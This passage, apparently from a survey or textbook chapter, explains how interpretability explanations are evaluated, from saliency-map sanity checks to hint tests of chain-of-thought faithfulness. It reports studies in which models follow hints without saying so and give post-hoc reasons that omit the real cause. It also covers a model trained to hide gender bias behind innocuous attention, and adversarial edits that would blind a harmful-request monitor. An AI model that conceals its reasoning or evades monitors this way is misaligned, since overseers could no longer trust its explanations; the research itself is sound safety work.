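To test whether an explanation would be different if the model were bad, an experimenter can ruin the model and compare the explanations before and after. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) did this for saliency maps, which are attributions drawn as heat maps over an image. The researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down. This destroys what the network has learned, so an explanation that depends on that learning should change drastically.

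The maps from plain gradients and from a method called GradCAM changed as the network deteriorated, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed. Any reassurance a doctor took from the two Guided methods' maps would be unwarranted, as with the polished interface.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks reached over 95% accuracy on the training images by memorizing them, but could only guess on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of a handwritten digit, probably because such methods mostly trace the edges in the image. An ordinary edge detector, which involves no trained model, produces very similar pictures.

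After several layers were randomized, maps from integrated gradients, a widely used method, still showed the outline of a bird, but their pattern of positive and negative scores was no longer related to the original. A person looking at the maps could easily have missed this change, which a program comparing the scores would have detected.

The check can disqualify a method, but passing it establishes little. A method that turned the network's weights into noise would pass, because different weights would produce different noise. Randomizing every weight is also a far cruder change than most real faults, so a map that changes under randomization may still stay the same when the network starts to use race.

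### Ablating circuits

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability run deletion tests inside the network. Suppose they think a small circuit is responsible for some behaviour. They ablate the rest of the network, replacing the activity of every component outside the circuit with something uninformative, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. If the full model prefers the right answer by a margin of 4 units and the circuit alone by 3.6, they might call the circuit 90% faithful.

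That percentage depends on how experimenters do the ablation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices they have to make, including what value to substitute for a component's activity. Setting the activity to zero may put the network into a state that no real input would produce, which is the same problem that strange inputs raise. Setting it to the average over many inputs keeps whatever those inputs have in common. Copying it from a different input keeps the activity realistic but brings in information about that input. Experimenters must also decide whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them, and whether to do it at every word or only at some. The paper compares several well-known studies, and no two of them made the same choices.

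Redundancy also makes ablation results harder to interpret. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that language models often have several routes to the same answer, and that when one is blocked another can take over. An ablation that changes nothing therefore does not prove that the component was unused in the intact model. The paper adds that detailed methods of this kind scale poorly to large models.

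Even a reliable faithfulness score has limits. A circuit that includes the entire network is perfectly faithful but explains nothing, so the score means little without the circuit's size. The score covers only the inputs tested, and the model may use different components for other inputs. It also doesn't measure whether the researchers have correctly described what the circuit does. If two groups found the same circuit in a loan model and one labelled it "neighbourhood" and the other "race", the ablation score would be the same.

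### The hint test for written reasoning

Because written reasoning is already in plain words, researchers may be tempted to rely on it without further analysis. Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o, a language model, to classify 1,000 recent papers on written reasoning. It classified 21.7% of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, as building a method or a safety argument that would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful.

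A model's stated reasoning can be unfaithful. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers traced how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. Inside the network, one route estimated the sum while others did the calculation. When asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

Few researchers can trace a computation in this detail, so most use an indirect test:

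1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with an added hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether its written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) gives an example. A model correctly answered "Mississippian" when asked which culture of temple-mound builders lived mainly on maize and squash. It switched to "Hohokam" when the prompt added that a Stanford professor favoured that answer. In one response, the model reasoned that Mississippian seemed to fit best but that it should respect the professor's choice. In another, it simply asserted that the Hohokam built temple mounds. Only the first response would have shown a reader why the model gave the wrong answer.

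DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, described the professor's influence in 59% of such cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which had no such training. The rate also depended heavily on the hint. R1 acknowledged a black square next to the suggested option 25% of the time, and a planted answer presented as its own earlier one 6% of the time. When the user merely asked "Are you sure?", all the models acknowledged the influence very rarely, if at all.

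The test has some built-in error. Chua and Evans found that models change their answers 1–5% of the time for no particular reason, and that they switched in roughly 10–30% of cases when given the hints. Some of these switches are therefore accidental, and reasoning that does not mention the hint is accurate in those cases.

### Results from 2026

The largest recent test, Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), covers 12 open-weight models. It used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all of which pointed to wrong answers. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in 69.7% of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no clear relation to size. Young cites an earlier study by Chen and colleagues that reported 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young's figure for R1 was 74.8%.

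These results don't show that R1 had become more faithful, because Young's hints were more explicit and the scoring method also matters a great deal. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) scored the same 10,276 cases in several ways. One method searched for telltale phrases and used a panel of three language models to decide the cases where the search found nothing. Another used a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint or just mentioned it.

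| Hint | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model gave this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A hidden tag marks this answer as correct | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from a stolen answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All cases | 82.6% | 69.7% |

For the professor hint, the methods disagreed on 885 cases, and the phrase search and panel gave the more favourable verdict in 883 of them. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of twelve models by one method and seventh by the other. Rates from different studies are therefore not comparable, and showing that a new model is "more faithful" than an old one requires testing both with the same hints and scoring.

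Faithfulness rates also depend on which trials are counted. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) tested 11 models and reports that they mentioned hints in only 20.7% of all trials. Those include many trials in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly, and it isn't unfaithful to leave out a hint that had no effect. Across all conditions of the main experiment, models chose the hinted answer in 1,281 trials and acknowledged the hint in 899 of them (70%), although about a third of the trials came with an instruction to report any hints.

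Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, and they said yes in 99.4% of replies. Mehta takes this as evidence of deliberate omission, but the question was leading and models are prone to agree. When the prompt told them to look for hints and there were none, they reported one in 68.2% of trials. In a follow-up experiment, the same instruction also raised the rate at which models followed misleading hints from 29.5% to 53.2%.

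Many users see only the final answer and a short justification, which are even less informative than the full reasoning. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time and the final answer about 28.6%. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment, but final answers may omit it simply because they are short.

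Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, found a similar gap by inserting sentences into models' reasoning. The insertions reliably changed the answers, so the reasoning affected the output. But when the researchers asked the models why their answers had changed, over 90% of the replies left out the most extreme insertions and gave unrelated reasons instead. An explanation a model writes after answering therefore deserves less confidence than the reasoning that came before the answer.

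### Does silence about a hint mean unfaithfulness?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test confuses unfaithfulness with incompleteness. Any short account of a large computation leaves things out, so reasoning that omits the hint may still describe other real causes of the answer. They took cases that had failed the hint test and replaced all of the written reasoning with three dots. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one it changed in 60%. The reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it did not mention the hint.

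They also sampled many responses to each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 responses mentioned the hint rose to nearly 90% for one small model. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each response is enough to produce about 89% over 16 responses (1 − 0.87¹⁶), and a user normally sees only one. With two less conspicuous kinds of hint, extra samples made little difference.

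The distinction between incomplete and unfaithful reasoning is fair, but it matters less when the omitted cause is the one that violates the contract. If a loan model's reasoning correctly describes the role of income but omits the role of race, it will still mislead a compliance officer. Barez and colleagues therefore make completeness, meaning the inclusion of every critical cause, a condition of faithfulness. They also point out that a low rate of acknowledgment on the hint test shows that the reasoning omits an important cause, but a high rate doesn't show that the rest of the reasoning is accurate.

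To test the rest of the reasoning, researchers delete individual steps and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) did this on simple artificial tasks. For MiniMax-M2.5, deleting a step changed the answer at least 66% of the time on every task. For three other models, including GPT-OSS-120B, the rate was 28–35% on reviews with mixed signals, such as bad acting and a beautiful story, which were where their reasoning generally mattered most. Yet GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints more often than MiniMax-M2.5 in Young's experiment (84.9% versus 73.1%). The two tests evidently measure different things, and neither measure should be called "faithfulness" without qualification. As with other deletion tests, the shortened reasoning may also be unlike anything the model would write, and a redundant route may supply the missing step.

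*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) used a simpler comparison that needs no deletion. It examined cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The reasoning given for opposite answers was 96% as similar as the reasoning given for matching answers. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer, though some of the other models had very few cases of opposite answers. This suggests that most of the reasoning text did not determine the answer, but a measure of overall similarity could miss a single decisive sentence.

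### Faithful accounts of bad reasoning

Many uses of explanations require faithfulness. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses race needs an explanation that would include race if the model used it. An engineer repairing a model that detects the hospital's scanner instead of the disease has to know that the model relies on the scanner. High fidelity is enough only for someone who wants to predict the model's outputs on familiar inputs.

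Faithfulness is a property of the explanation, not of the model. If a loan classifier refuses people because of their race and the explanation names race, then deleting race will change the output and the explanation will score high on comprehensiveness. Barez and colleagues make the same distinction for written reasoning. They say a faithful account need not be sound, meaning that it need not follow proper standards such as logic or the law, because the model itself can reason incorrectly.

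In Young's experiment with the hint test, the highest acknowledgment rate for any model and hint was 98.1%, for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale with the stolen answer key. Nearly all of those responses accurately record the model using an answer that the prompt said was stolen. The record is useful because a reader can reject the answer, but the high score is not a reason to trust the model.

Models with similar faithfulness scores can behave differently. In the same experiment, DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 acknowledged the hints they followed at almost the same rate, 74.8% and 73.1%. But misleading hints changed R1's answer 41.2% of the time on average, and MiniMax-M2.5's 20.2% of the time. If the contract is to answer correctly despite a misleading prompt, R1 broke it about twice as often.

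## Robustness to perturbation

Interpretability papers use "robustness" for two different claims. One is that small changes to a model's input don't change its output. DeepSeek-R1 is not robust in this sense when a misleading hint changes its answer. The other claim, also called stability, is that small changes to the input don't change the explanation. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other. A loan model could give an applicant the same score after a trivial change in income while its explanation switches from "income" to "age", and another model's score could change a lot while its explanation stays the same.

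### Measuring the stability of an explanation

Let Φ(x) be the explanation for input x, written as a list of scores with one score per feature. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, compare how far apart two explanations are with how far apart their inputs are. Their measure, an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant, is

L(x) = the maximum of ‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖ / ‖x − y‖ over inputs y within a distance ε of x,

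where ‖ ‖ stands for ordinary distance. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leave out the division and call the result max-sensitivity:

S(x) = the maximum of ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖ over inputs y within a distance r of x.

Low values of L and S mean that the explanation is stable. Suppose two applicants' inputs are 0.1 apart, and the scores for income and age are (0.8, 0.2) for one and (0.2, 0.8) for the other. The explanations are about 0.85 apart, so L is at least about 0.85/0.1 = 8.5, and S is at least about 0.85 if the search includes inputs 0.1 apart. If an explanation jumps suddenly, L can grow without limit as the two inputs get closer, while S stays finite, so S is easier to estimate from random samples.

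Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that no single value of L is ideal, so they use it only to compare methods. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) reviewed 362 publications on automatic tests of explanations. They treat stability, which they call continuity, as one of seven desirable properties and list it separately from fidelity.

### Fragile attributions

Early work found that popular attribution methods were unstable. In one of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's examples, an almost invisible change to a photograph of a bull mastiff barely affected the classifier's probability for that breed (0.7308 versus 0.7307) but produced a very different saliency map. In their tests on handwritten digits, small changes significantly altered every method's explanations, LIME's most of all.

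Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested three attribution methods on 512 correctly classified images. When they randomly raised or lowered every pixel value by 8 units, on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. A viewer would probably notice less change than this figure suggests, because the random noise left the overall shape of the maps mostly intact. Changes designed to mislead had a larger effect. One moved the highlighted region from a truck to a cloud above it, although the classifier still recognized the truck.

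An unstable gradient map may still describe the model accurately, and Ghorbani and colleagues don't conclude that the methods are broken. A plain gradient map describes the network's sensitivity at one exact input, so it can be correct both before and after the input changes. In a linear model, the sensitivities are the same at every input, so the map can't change. A neural network behaves more like many linear pieces joined together, and a tiny step from one piece to the next can change the sensitivities completely.

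### A constant explanation and a switching model

A bank could explain every decision with "Your income was the main factor." Since this explanation never changes, L and S are both zero, the best possible scores. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that a constant explanation is optimal by their measure but uninformative. The bank would get the same scores if its model used race or had random weights, so a good stability score is not evidence that the model is trustworthy.

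A correct explanation can also get a terrible score. Suppose a loan model has three inputs: a neighbourhood rating x₁, an income rating x₂, and x₃, the number of years the applicant has been a customer, minus two. The model works like this:

- If x₃ is negative, the score is x₁.
- Otherwise, the score is x₂.

The model judges new customers by neighbourhood and established ones by income, so the correct weights on neighbourhood and income are (1, 0) for new customers and (0, 1) for established ones. Suppose two applicants, one new and one established, differ only in x₃, which is −0.01 for one and 0.01 for the other. Their inputs are 0.02 apart and their explanations are 1.41 apart, so L is at least 70.7. If the x₃ values are −0.001 and 0.001, L is at least 707. S is 1.41, the worst possible value for non-negative weights that add up to one.

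A smooth explanation would score better, but near the two-year mark it would show the model weighing neighbourhood and income about equally for both applicants, which is false in each case. If the contract forbids judging people by neighbourhood, this explanation would understate the breach for the new customer.

The model's output may not change at the switch. If both of an applicant's ratings are 0.6, the score is 0.6 on either side of the two-year mark, but for different reasons.

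### When instability is a defect

The best practical argument for stability is that people cannot act on an explanation that varies with noise. Ghorbani and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses a saliency map to decide where to take a biopsy. If invisible noise would have moved the highlighted region, the map is a poor guide for the biopsy, even if it describes the network correctly.

How stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola suggest that an engineer debugging a model may want to see every influence on the output, including erratic ones. But someone who wants to understand the model and what it predicts needs the influences that hold across similar inputs. For that purpose, they argue, the explanation may need to be more stable than the model.

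Instability can also show that an explanation is wrong. If a model responds to changes in the same way at two neighbouring inputs, two very different accounts of those responses can't both be right. Yeh and colleagues prove a version of this using infidelity, which they define as the average squared error from using an explanation's scores to predict how the output will respond to substantial changes in the input. If the explanation varies much more than the model does around some input, infidelity must be high somewhere nearby.

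This argument depends on the model responding to input changes in the same way as before, which is a stronger condition than an unchanged output. For the applicant rated 0.6 both times, a higher income would raise the score on only one side of the two-year mark, so the explanation should change. Likewise, the steady probability for the bull mastiff doesn't prove that either saliency map was wrong.

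SmoothGrad averages an explanation over many slightly noisy copies of the input to make it more stable. On handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues found that it cut the max-sensitivity of plain gradients from 0.86 to 0.23 and their infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. Moderate smoothing can therefore make an explanation both more stable and more accurate.

But smoothing can also make an explanation more stable without making it better. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that the Lipschitz constant of a SmoothGrad explanation is at most g/(2σ), where g is the size of the model's largest gradient and σ is the amount of noise. Doubling the noise halves this limit, and with enough noise the explanation is nearly constant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) says that stability and fidelity are not strictly opposed, but that accuracy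 at one input conflicts with accuracy averaged over its neighbourhood. An applicant close to the two-year mark needs the explanation to be accurate for their own application.

Yeh and colleagues also tested whether people could use the explanations. They trained two classifiers to tell birds from frogs in captioned images. One relied on the picture and the other on the caption, and 16 people tried to tell from the explanations which classifier was which. They were right 47% of the time with plain gradients and 50% with smoothed ones, no better than guessing, even though smoothing had lowered infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38. With an explanation built to minimize infidelity, they were right 88% of the time. Its designers had given that method an advantage by tuning it to the difference between the two halves of the image, but the result suggests that a smoother map is not necessarily more informative.

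### Sparse-autoencoder features

Similar problems affect the features that sparse autoencoders find in language models. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed a single token (a word or part of one) in short texts and compared the most active features before and after. When they replaced a word with a synonym, 66–73% of those features were still among the most active, compared with only about 20–30% when they searched for the most disruptive replacement.

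To find out whether the model or the autoencoder was responsible, Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the model's own activity to recognize a broad property of the text, such as whether a request was harmful. After the disruptive replacements, these classifiers missed the property at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before. Li and colleagues conclude that the model's representation of the text was largely intact and that the autoencoder's features were fragile. Their conclusion is reasonable but not certain, because a classifier for one broad property could keep working even if much of the model's other activity changed.

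Synonyms never switched off any of the strongest features tracked, so the feature turnover they caused was probably among weaker ones. Deliberate attacks are a more serious problem because they could switch off about 90% of the selected features. A monitor that checks for a "harmful request" feature could then miss a harmful request that the model still recognizes.

*Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) attributes brittle features to how researchers train autoencoders. One known fault is that a specific feature can take over cases that a more general feature should also cover, even when the autoencoder reconstructs the model's activity accurately. Randomly replacing tokens during training reduced this fault and improved performance on unfamiliar data.

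### Robust models

A typical robustness score for a classifier is the share of test inputs it still classifies correctly after an attack that may change each pixel by up to ε. This is direct evidence for a narrow claim, that the model will be correct on similar inputs if nobody alters them by more than ε. A model that often made mistakes on such inputs would get a lower score, provided that the attack was strong enough to find them. The score has to include accuracy because a model that refuses every loan never changes its output when the application changes, however inaccurate it is.

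A robustness score covers only the changes tested. A classifier that recognizes one hospital's scanner instead of the disease may withstand faint pixel noise and still fail at another hospital. *Explainability-Guided Defense* (Wang, Nayyem and colleagues, 2026) reports that, under the strongest attack it tested, its improved classifier averaged 60% accuracy across twelve kinds of corrupted image, but only 2% on foggy ones.

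### Crediting the interpretability method

A gain in robustness counts in favour of an interpretability method only if the method caused it. To test this, an experimenter needs a comparison model that is identical except that it lacks the method.

Wang and colleagues report large gains in robustness that they link to interpretability. They use LIME to help identify pixels the classifier shouldn't rely on, then train it to rely on them less. Under a simple attack, accuracy on a standard set of small photographs rose from 22% to 50%. But the new training also included images altered by that same attack, a standard defence called adversarial training, which can raise robustness without LIME. Although their conclusion mentions ablation studies, they report results only for the original classifier and the fully retrained one. A fairer baseline would be adversarial training alone, or the full procedure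 with randomly chosen pixels in place of those LIME helped identify.

*Causal Interpretability for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that more robust models scored higher on interpretability, and infers that its own model's robustness "stems from its enhanced interpretability". But one of its interpretability measures is how large a change an attacker must make to fool the model. This is also a measure of robustness, so part of the correlation comes from the choice of measure.

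Making a model more robust may also make it more interpretable. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) describes earlier findings that adversarial training gives image classifiers saliency maps that match features people perceive. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), this doesn't hold for all other kinds of data, and where it doesn't, adversarial training can even make explanations less faithful.

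Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Interpretability*, make a better comparison. They trained simple image classifiers on ordinary features, which often respond to several unrelated things, and on more interpretable features, which mostly respond to one. With correct training labels, the classifiers were about equally accurate (66.8% with ordinary features, 66.2% with features from a sparse autoencoder). When the experimenters scrambled 90% of the labels, accuracy was 34.4% with ordinary features and 45.9% with the autoencoder's. The classifiers differed in their features, so the gain can be attributed to the more interpretable ones. This result supports trusting the classifier to tolerate bad training labels, but it is little evidence about whether the classifier will resist an attack.

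In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) inserted a sparse autoencoder into each of six language models, so that later layers received its reconstruction instead of the original activity. They left the models' weights unchanged. They then measured how often attacks that append text to a request made the model produce harmful output. The median success rate of one attack fell from 55% to 19%, and another's fell from 19% to 10%. In one model, they also varied how many features the autoencoder could use at once. Attacks designed for the original model succeeded 0.9% of the time with about 11 active features and 21.2% with about 310.

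This is good evidence that the autoencoder caused the gain, but the gain may not come from its features being interpretable. Saiyed and colleagues suggest that the autoencoder acts as a bottleneck. If so, an equally narrow bottleneck with meaningless features might work just as well. The benefit also depended on how the researchers measured harm. On a set of ready-made attack prompts, the average success rate fell from 23% to 16% according to one automatic judge. According to another, it fell from 45% to 41%, which is within the margin of error. Inserting the autoencoder at some layers also made the model more likely to produce harmful output when there was no attack.

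Any gain in robustness applies to the modified model. Using a sparse autoencoder only to read a model's activity changes nothing in the model, so the model remains as easy to attack as before.

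## Agreement with human judgement

Plausibility is how far an explanation agrees with what people think a good reason would be. Plausibility, unlike fidelity or faithfulness, can be scored without running the model. A researcher needs only the explanation and either people's opinions or a record of the reasons people gave earlier.

A plausibility score compares an explanation with human expectations, and the explanation may be wrong about the model. This is easy to miss because researchers often describe plausibility as if it were a property of the model. Dembinsky and colleagues, for example, list it among their desirable properties and illustrate what users expect with the sentence "The model focuses on what a human would focus on".

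### Overlap with words that people marked

For the ERASER benchmark, annotators marked the passages that support the right answer. DeYoung and colleagues compare a model's highlights with these human rationales using three scores:

- Token F1 is 2PR/(P + R). Precision, P, is the share of highlighted words that people also marked, and recall, R, is the share of marked words that the model highlighted.
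- Intersection over union (IOU) is the number of words that two passages share, divided by the number that appear in either. A highlighted passage counts as a match if its IOU with a human-marked passage is above 0.5, and the benchmark reports an F1 score for these matches.
- AUPRC is for methods that give every word a score. It summarizes precision and recall as the cut-off for highlighting a word moves from strict to lenient.

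Suppose a review calls a film "a dull, lifeless and utterly predictable mess". An annotator marks the six words from "dull" to "mess", and the explanation highlights "a dull, lifeless and". Precision is 3/4 and recall is 3/6, so token F1 is 0.6. The IOU is 3/7, or 0.43, which counts as a complete miss. If the explanation had also highlighted "utterly", the IOU would have been 4/7, or 0.57, which counts as a match.

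People disagree with each other about rationales, so perfect overlap isn't a realistic target. DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority and found an average F1 of 0.80 for film reviews and 0.62 for yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles.

DeYoung and colleagues state that agreement with human rationales does not establish that the model relied on them. Agreement doesn't establish that the model is accurate either. *Why do you think that?* (2020) lists results for one system trained with and without human rationales. On MultiRC, a reading test, training with the rationales raised token F1 from 0 to 45.6 out of 100, but the score for correct answers rose only from 64.8 to 65.5. On film reviews, it slightly lowered both scores.

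### Heat maps and expert ratings

Researchers score heat maps over medical images in much the same way. They turn the most strongly highlighted part of the map into a mask and compute its IOU with the region a radiologist marked, as described in *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics*.

If a doctor uses a saliency map to find an abnormality, the right measure is how well the map overlaps the abnormality. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) scores maps by pixel overlap for this reason, and warns that using them in place of a purpose-built detector is dangerous. But the same score is not evidence of how the classifier reached its diagnosis.

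*Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) tested whether the maps would get worse if the classifier did, first by randomizing its weights, as Adebayo and colleagues had done, and separately by retraining it on randomly flipped labels. Randomizing the weights badly degraded GradCAM's maps. Maps from three other methods, including plain gradients, did not degrade significantly in either test, so for those methods good overlap would be poor evidence that the classifier had learned anything. Plain gradient maps did change in Adebayo and colleagues' original check, so the result probably depends on the network and the images.

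Other papers use expert ratings. In *A joint convolutional-recurrent neural network with an attention mechanism*, five neuroradiologists rated heat maps over 2,500 slices of brain scans on a four-point scale from bad to excellent. They didn't know which of two methods had produced each map, which prevented favouritism. But radiologists know where the bleeding is, not which pixels the network used, so their ratings can only reflect how well a map matches the bleeding.

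Low ratings are also hard to interpret. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist checked 150 maps from a conventional network. Only 37 highlighted the slice containing the lesion, and none pointed to its core. The network may have relied on the wrong part of the scan, or the maps may have misrepresented what it relied on. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey, notes the same ambiguity for any explanation that looks unreasonable.

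### Labels for internal features

A sparse autoencoder can find tens of thousands of features in a language model, too many for people to label, so researchers have another language model write the labels. It reads texts that activate a feature and writes a label such as "words about cooking". Researchers test whether a rater, usually also a language model, can use the label to predict where the feature is active. In a version called fuzzing, the rater sees texts with certain words marked and judges from the label whether the feature is active on those words.

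Fuzzing is a better test than asking whether a label sounds sensible, because it checks the rater's answers against the network's real activity. But *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that a network can score well without having learned anything. The paper compared autoencoders trained on language models of various sizes with autoencoders trained on copies of the same models with random weights. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores differed more for small models.

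This is probably because a random network still preserves some information about which word it is processing. A feature that responds only to the word "the" is easy to label but gives no information about what the network has learned. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few. The average label score doesn't reflect this difference, so Heap and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report scores for a randomized model alongside those for the trained model.

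### The case for separate scores

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers must score plausibility and faithfulness separately, and should not use human judgement to score faithfulness. People can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because they would have to know how the model works, and if they knew that, they wouldn't need the explanation.

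Human-marked rationales record why the right answer is right, but an explanation also has to account for the model's wrong answers. An annotator's idea of what the model should have done doesn't show what it did. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) adds that human expectations are independent of the model. If a model relies on something odd, a faithful explanation will report it and score lower for disagreeing with the annotators.

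Jacovi and Goldberg's main example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. If the explanation cited the defendant's shoe size, the judge would become suspicious, whether or not it was faithful. A plausible but unfaithful explanation would not raise that suspicion, which is why they say it may be the worst case.

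They also describe an imaginary system in which such an explanation is useful. The system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to reject answers when punctuation is highlighted, so they make better decisions, even though the highlights never show how the model reached its answer. Plausibility can therefore be a useful signal of correctness, but only if it drops when the model is wrong. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people often found language models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were incorrect.

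### A biased model with respectable highlights

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) built a model whose explanation hides its reliance on gender. They trained networks to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, after removing most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data so that gender became a useful cue. One network was 96.4% accurate, compared with 93.3% for a network of the same design whose input excluded gender words. The first network's attention weights served as its explanation, and about half of the total weight fell on words such as "Ms." and "he".

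They then retrained the network with an extra penalty of −λ log(1 − g), where g is the share of attention on gender words and λ sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is zero when g is zero and grows without limit as g approaches 1. With λ at 0.1, the share fell from 50.3% to 0.08% and accuracy stayed at 96.4%. The network was evidently still using gender words, because its accuracy without them was about three points lower. This was possible because this kind of network mixes information between neighbouring words before it applies attention, so the weight on "medicine" may partly be weight on "Ms."

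Suppose a biography says that Ms. X practices family medicine, and an annotator marks "practices family medicine" as the reason to answer "physician". If the original network highlights "Ms." and "medicine", precision is 1/2, recall is 1/3, and the plausibility score, token F1, is 0.4. If the retrained network highlights "family" and "medicine", token F1 is 0.8. The score doubles because "family" has replaced "Ms.", the one highlighted word that revealed the bias.

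Pruthi and colleagues showed three graduate students 50 predictions with each kind of highlighting. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original highlights and none when they saw the manipulated ones. Yet they rated the manipulated highlights almost as highly for capturing what drove the predictions (2.67 out of 4, compared with 3.00). Three raters is very few, though they agreed almost perfectly. The result also fits the bail study, in which law students trusted a biased classifier when the surrogate left out race.

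Pruthi and colleagues produced misleading explanations deliberately, but such explanations could also arise by accident. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a text generator trained on human-written explanations will produce plausible explanations that are not guaranteed to be faithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues make a similar point about language models that explain themselves, because these models are trained to give coherent, helpful answers and tend to agree with the user.

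### When agreement is informative

Agreement with human judgement presumably has some bearing on trust, since we trust a doctor more when the doctor's reasons are good. Jacovi and Goldberg accept this in their later paper with Marasović and Miller. They call trust based on a model's reasoning "intrinsic" and give two conditions for it. The user must understand the model's true reasoning process, and that process must match the user's expectations of good reasoning. For example, a user might expect that the number of commas in a text shouldn't affect the decision.

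A plausibility score is relevant to the second condition only if the first is met. If deletion tests or similar evidence have shown that a loan model's explanations are faithful, then an explanation that names income is reassuring and one that names race is a reason to withdraw the model. Without that evidence, the bank can't learn much about its model from either explanation. Nauta and colleagues cite the view that checking whether an explanation "looks reasonable" tests only the model's accuracy. The check doesn't reliably test accuracy either, because an unfaithful explanation can look reasonable when the model is inaccurate.

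When an explanation is known to be faithful, its disagreement with human judgement is often more valuable than agreement. It can show, for example, that a classifier relies on which scanner the hospital used. Researchers who choose between explanation methods by their plausibility scores will tend to discard the methods that reveal such problems.

The expectations also have to be sound. Jacovi and colleagues note that a layperson can follow a small decision tree for an expert task and still have no basis for trusting it, because they don't know what good reasoning would look like. Herrewijnen and colleagues similarly object that most plausibility studies ignore the raters' expertise. A medical explanation full of technical terms may convince a layperson even though a doctor would spot the error in it. They also object to using a single reference explanation for subjective tasks where reasonable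 people disagree, such as detecting hate speech.

ERASER scores also provide little evidence about trust, since only two or three of the seven datasets met Jacovi and colleagues' criteria for effort and risk. Texts in one of the datasets that failed average 16 words or word fragments, so a person can read the text and answer without the model. The dataset with the clearest real stakes contains clinical trial reports, which average 4,761 words or word fragments. It is also the only one for which DeYoung and colleagues give no figure for agreement between annotators.

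This objection applies to trust more than to trustworthiness. An expert can check a model's reasoning without being vulnerable to its mistakes, as a teacher does when marking a student's work. High agreement on an easy dataset could therefore still be evidence about the model, if the explanations were faithful.

### Language models as judges

Researchers increasingly use language models to judge explanations because human raters are slow and expensive. The models often seem to give high scores for the wrong reasons. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites evidence that their scores are frequently based on a different interpretation of a criterion from the one in the prompt.

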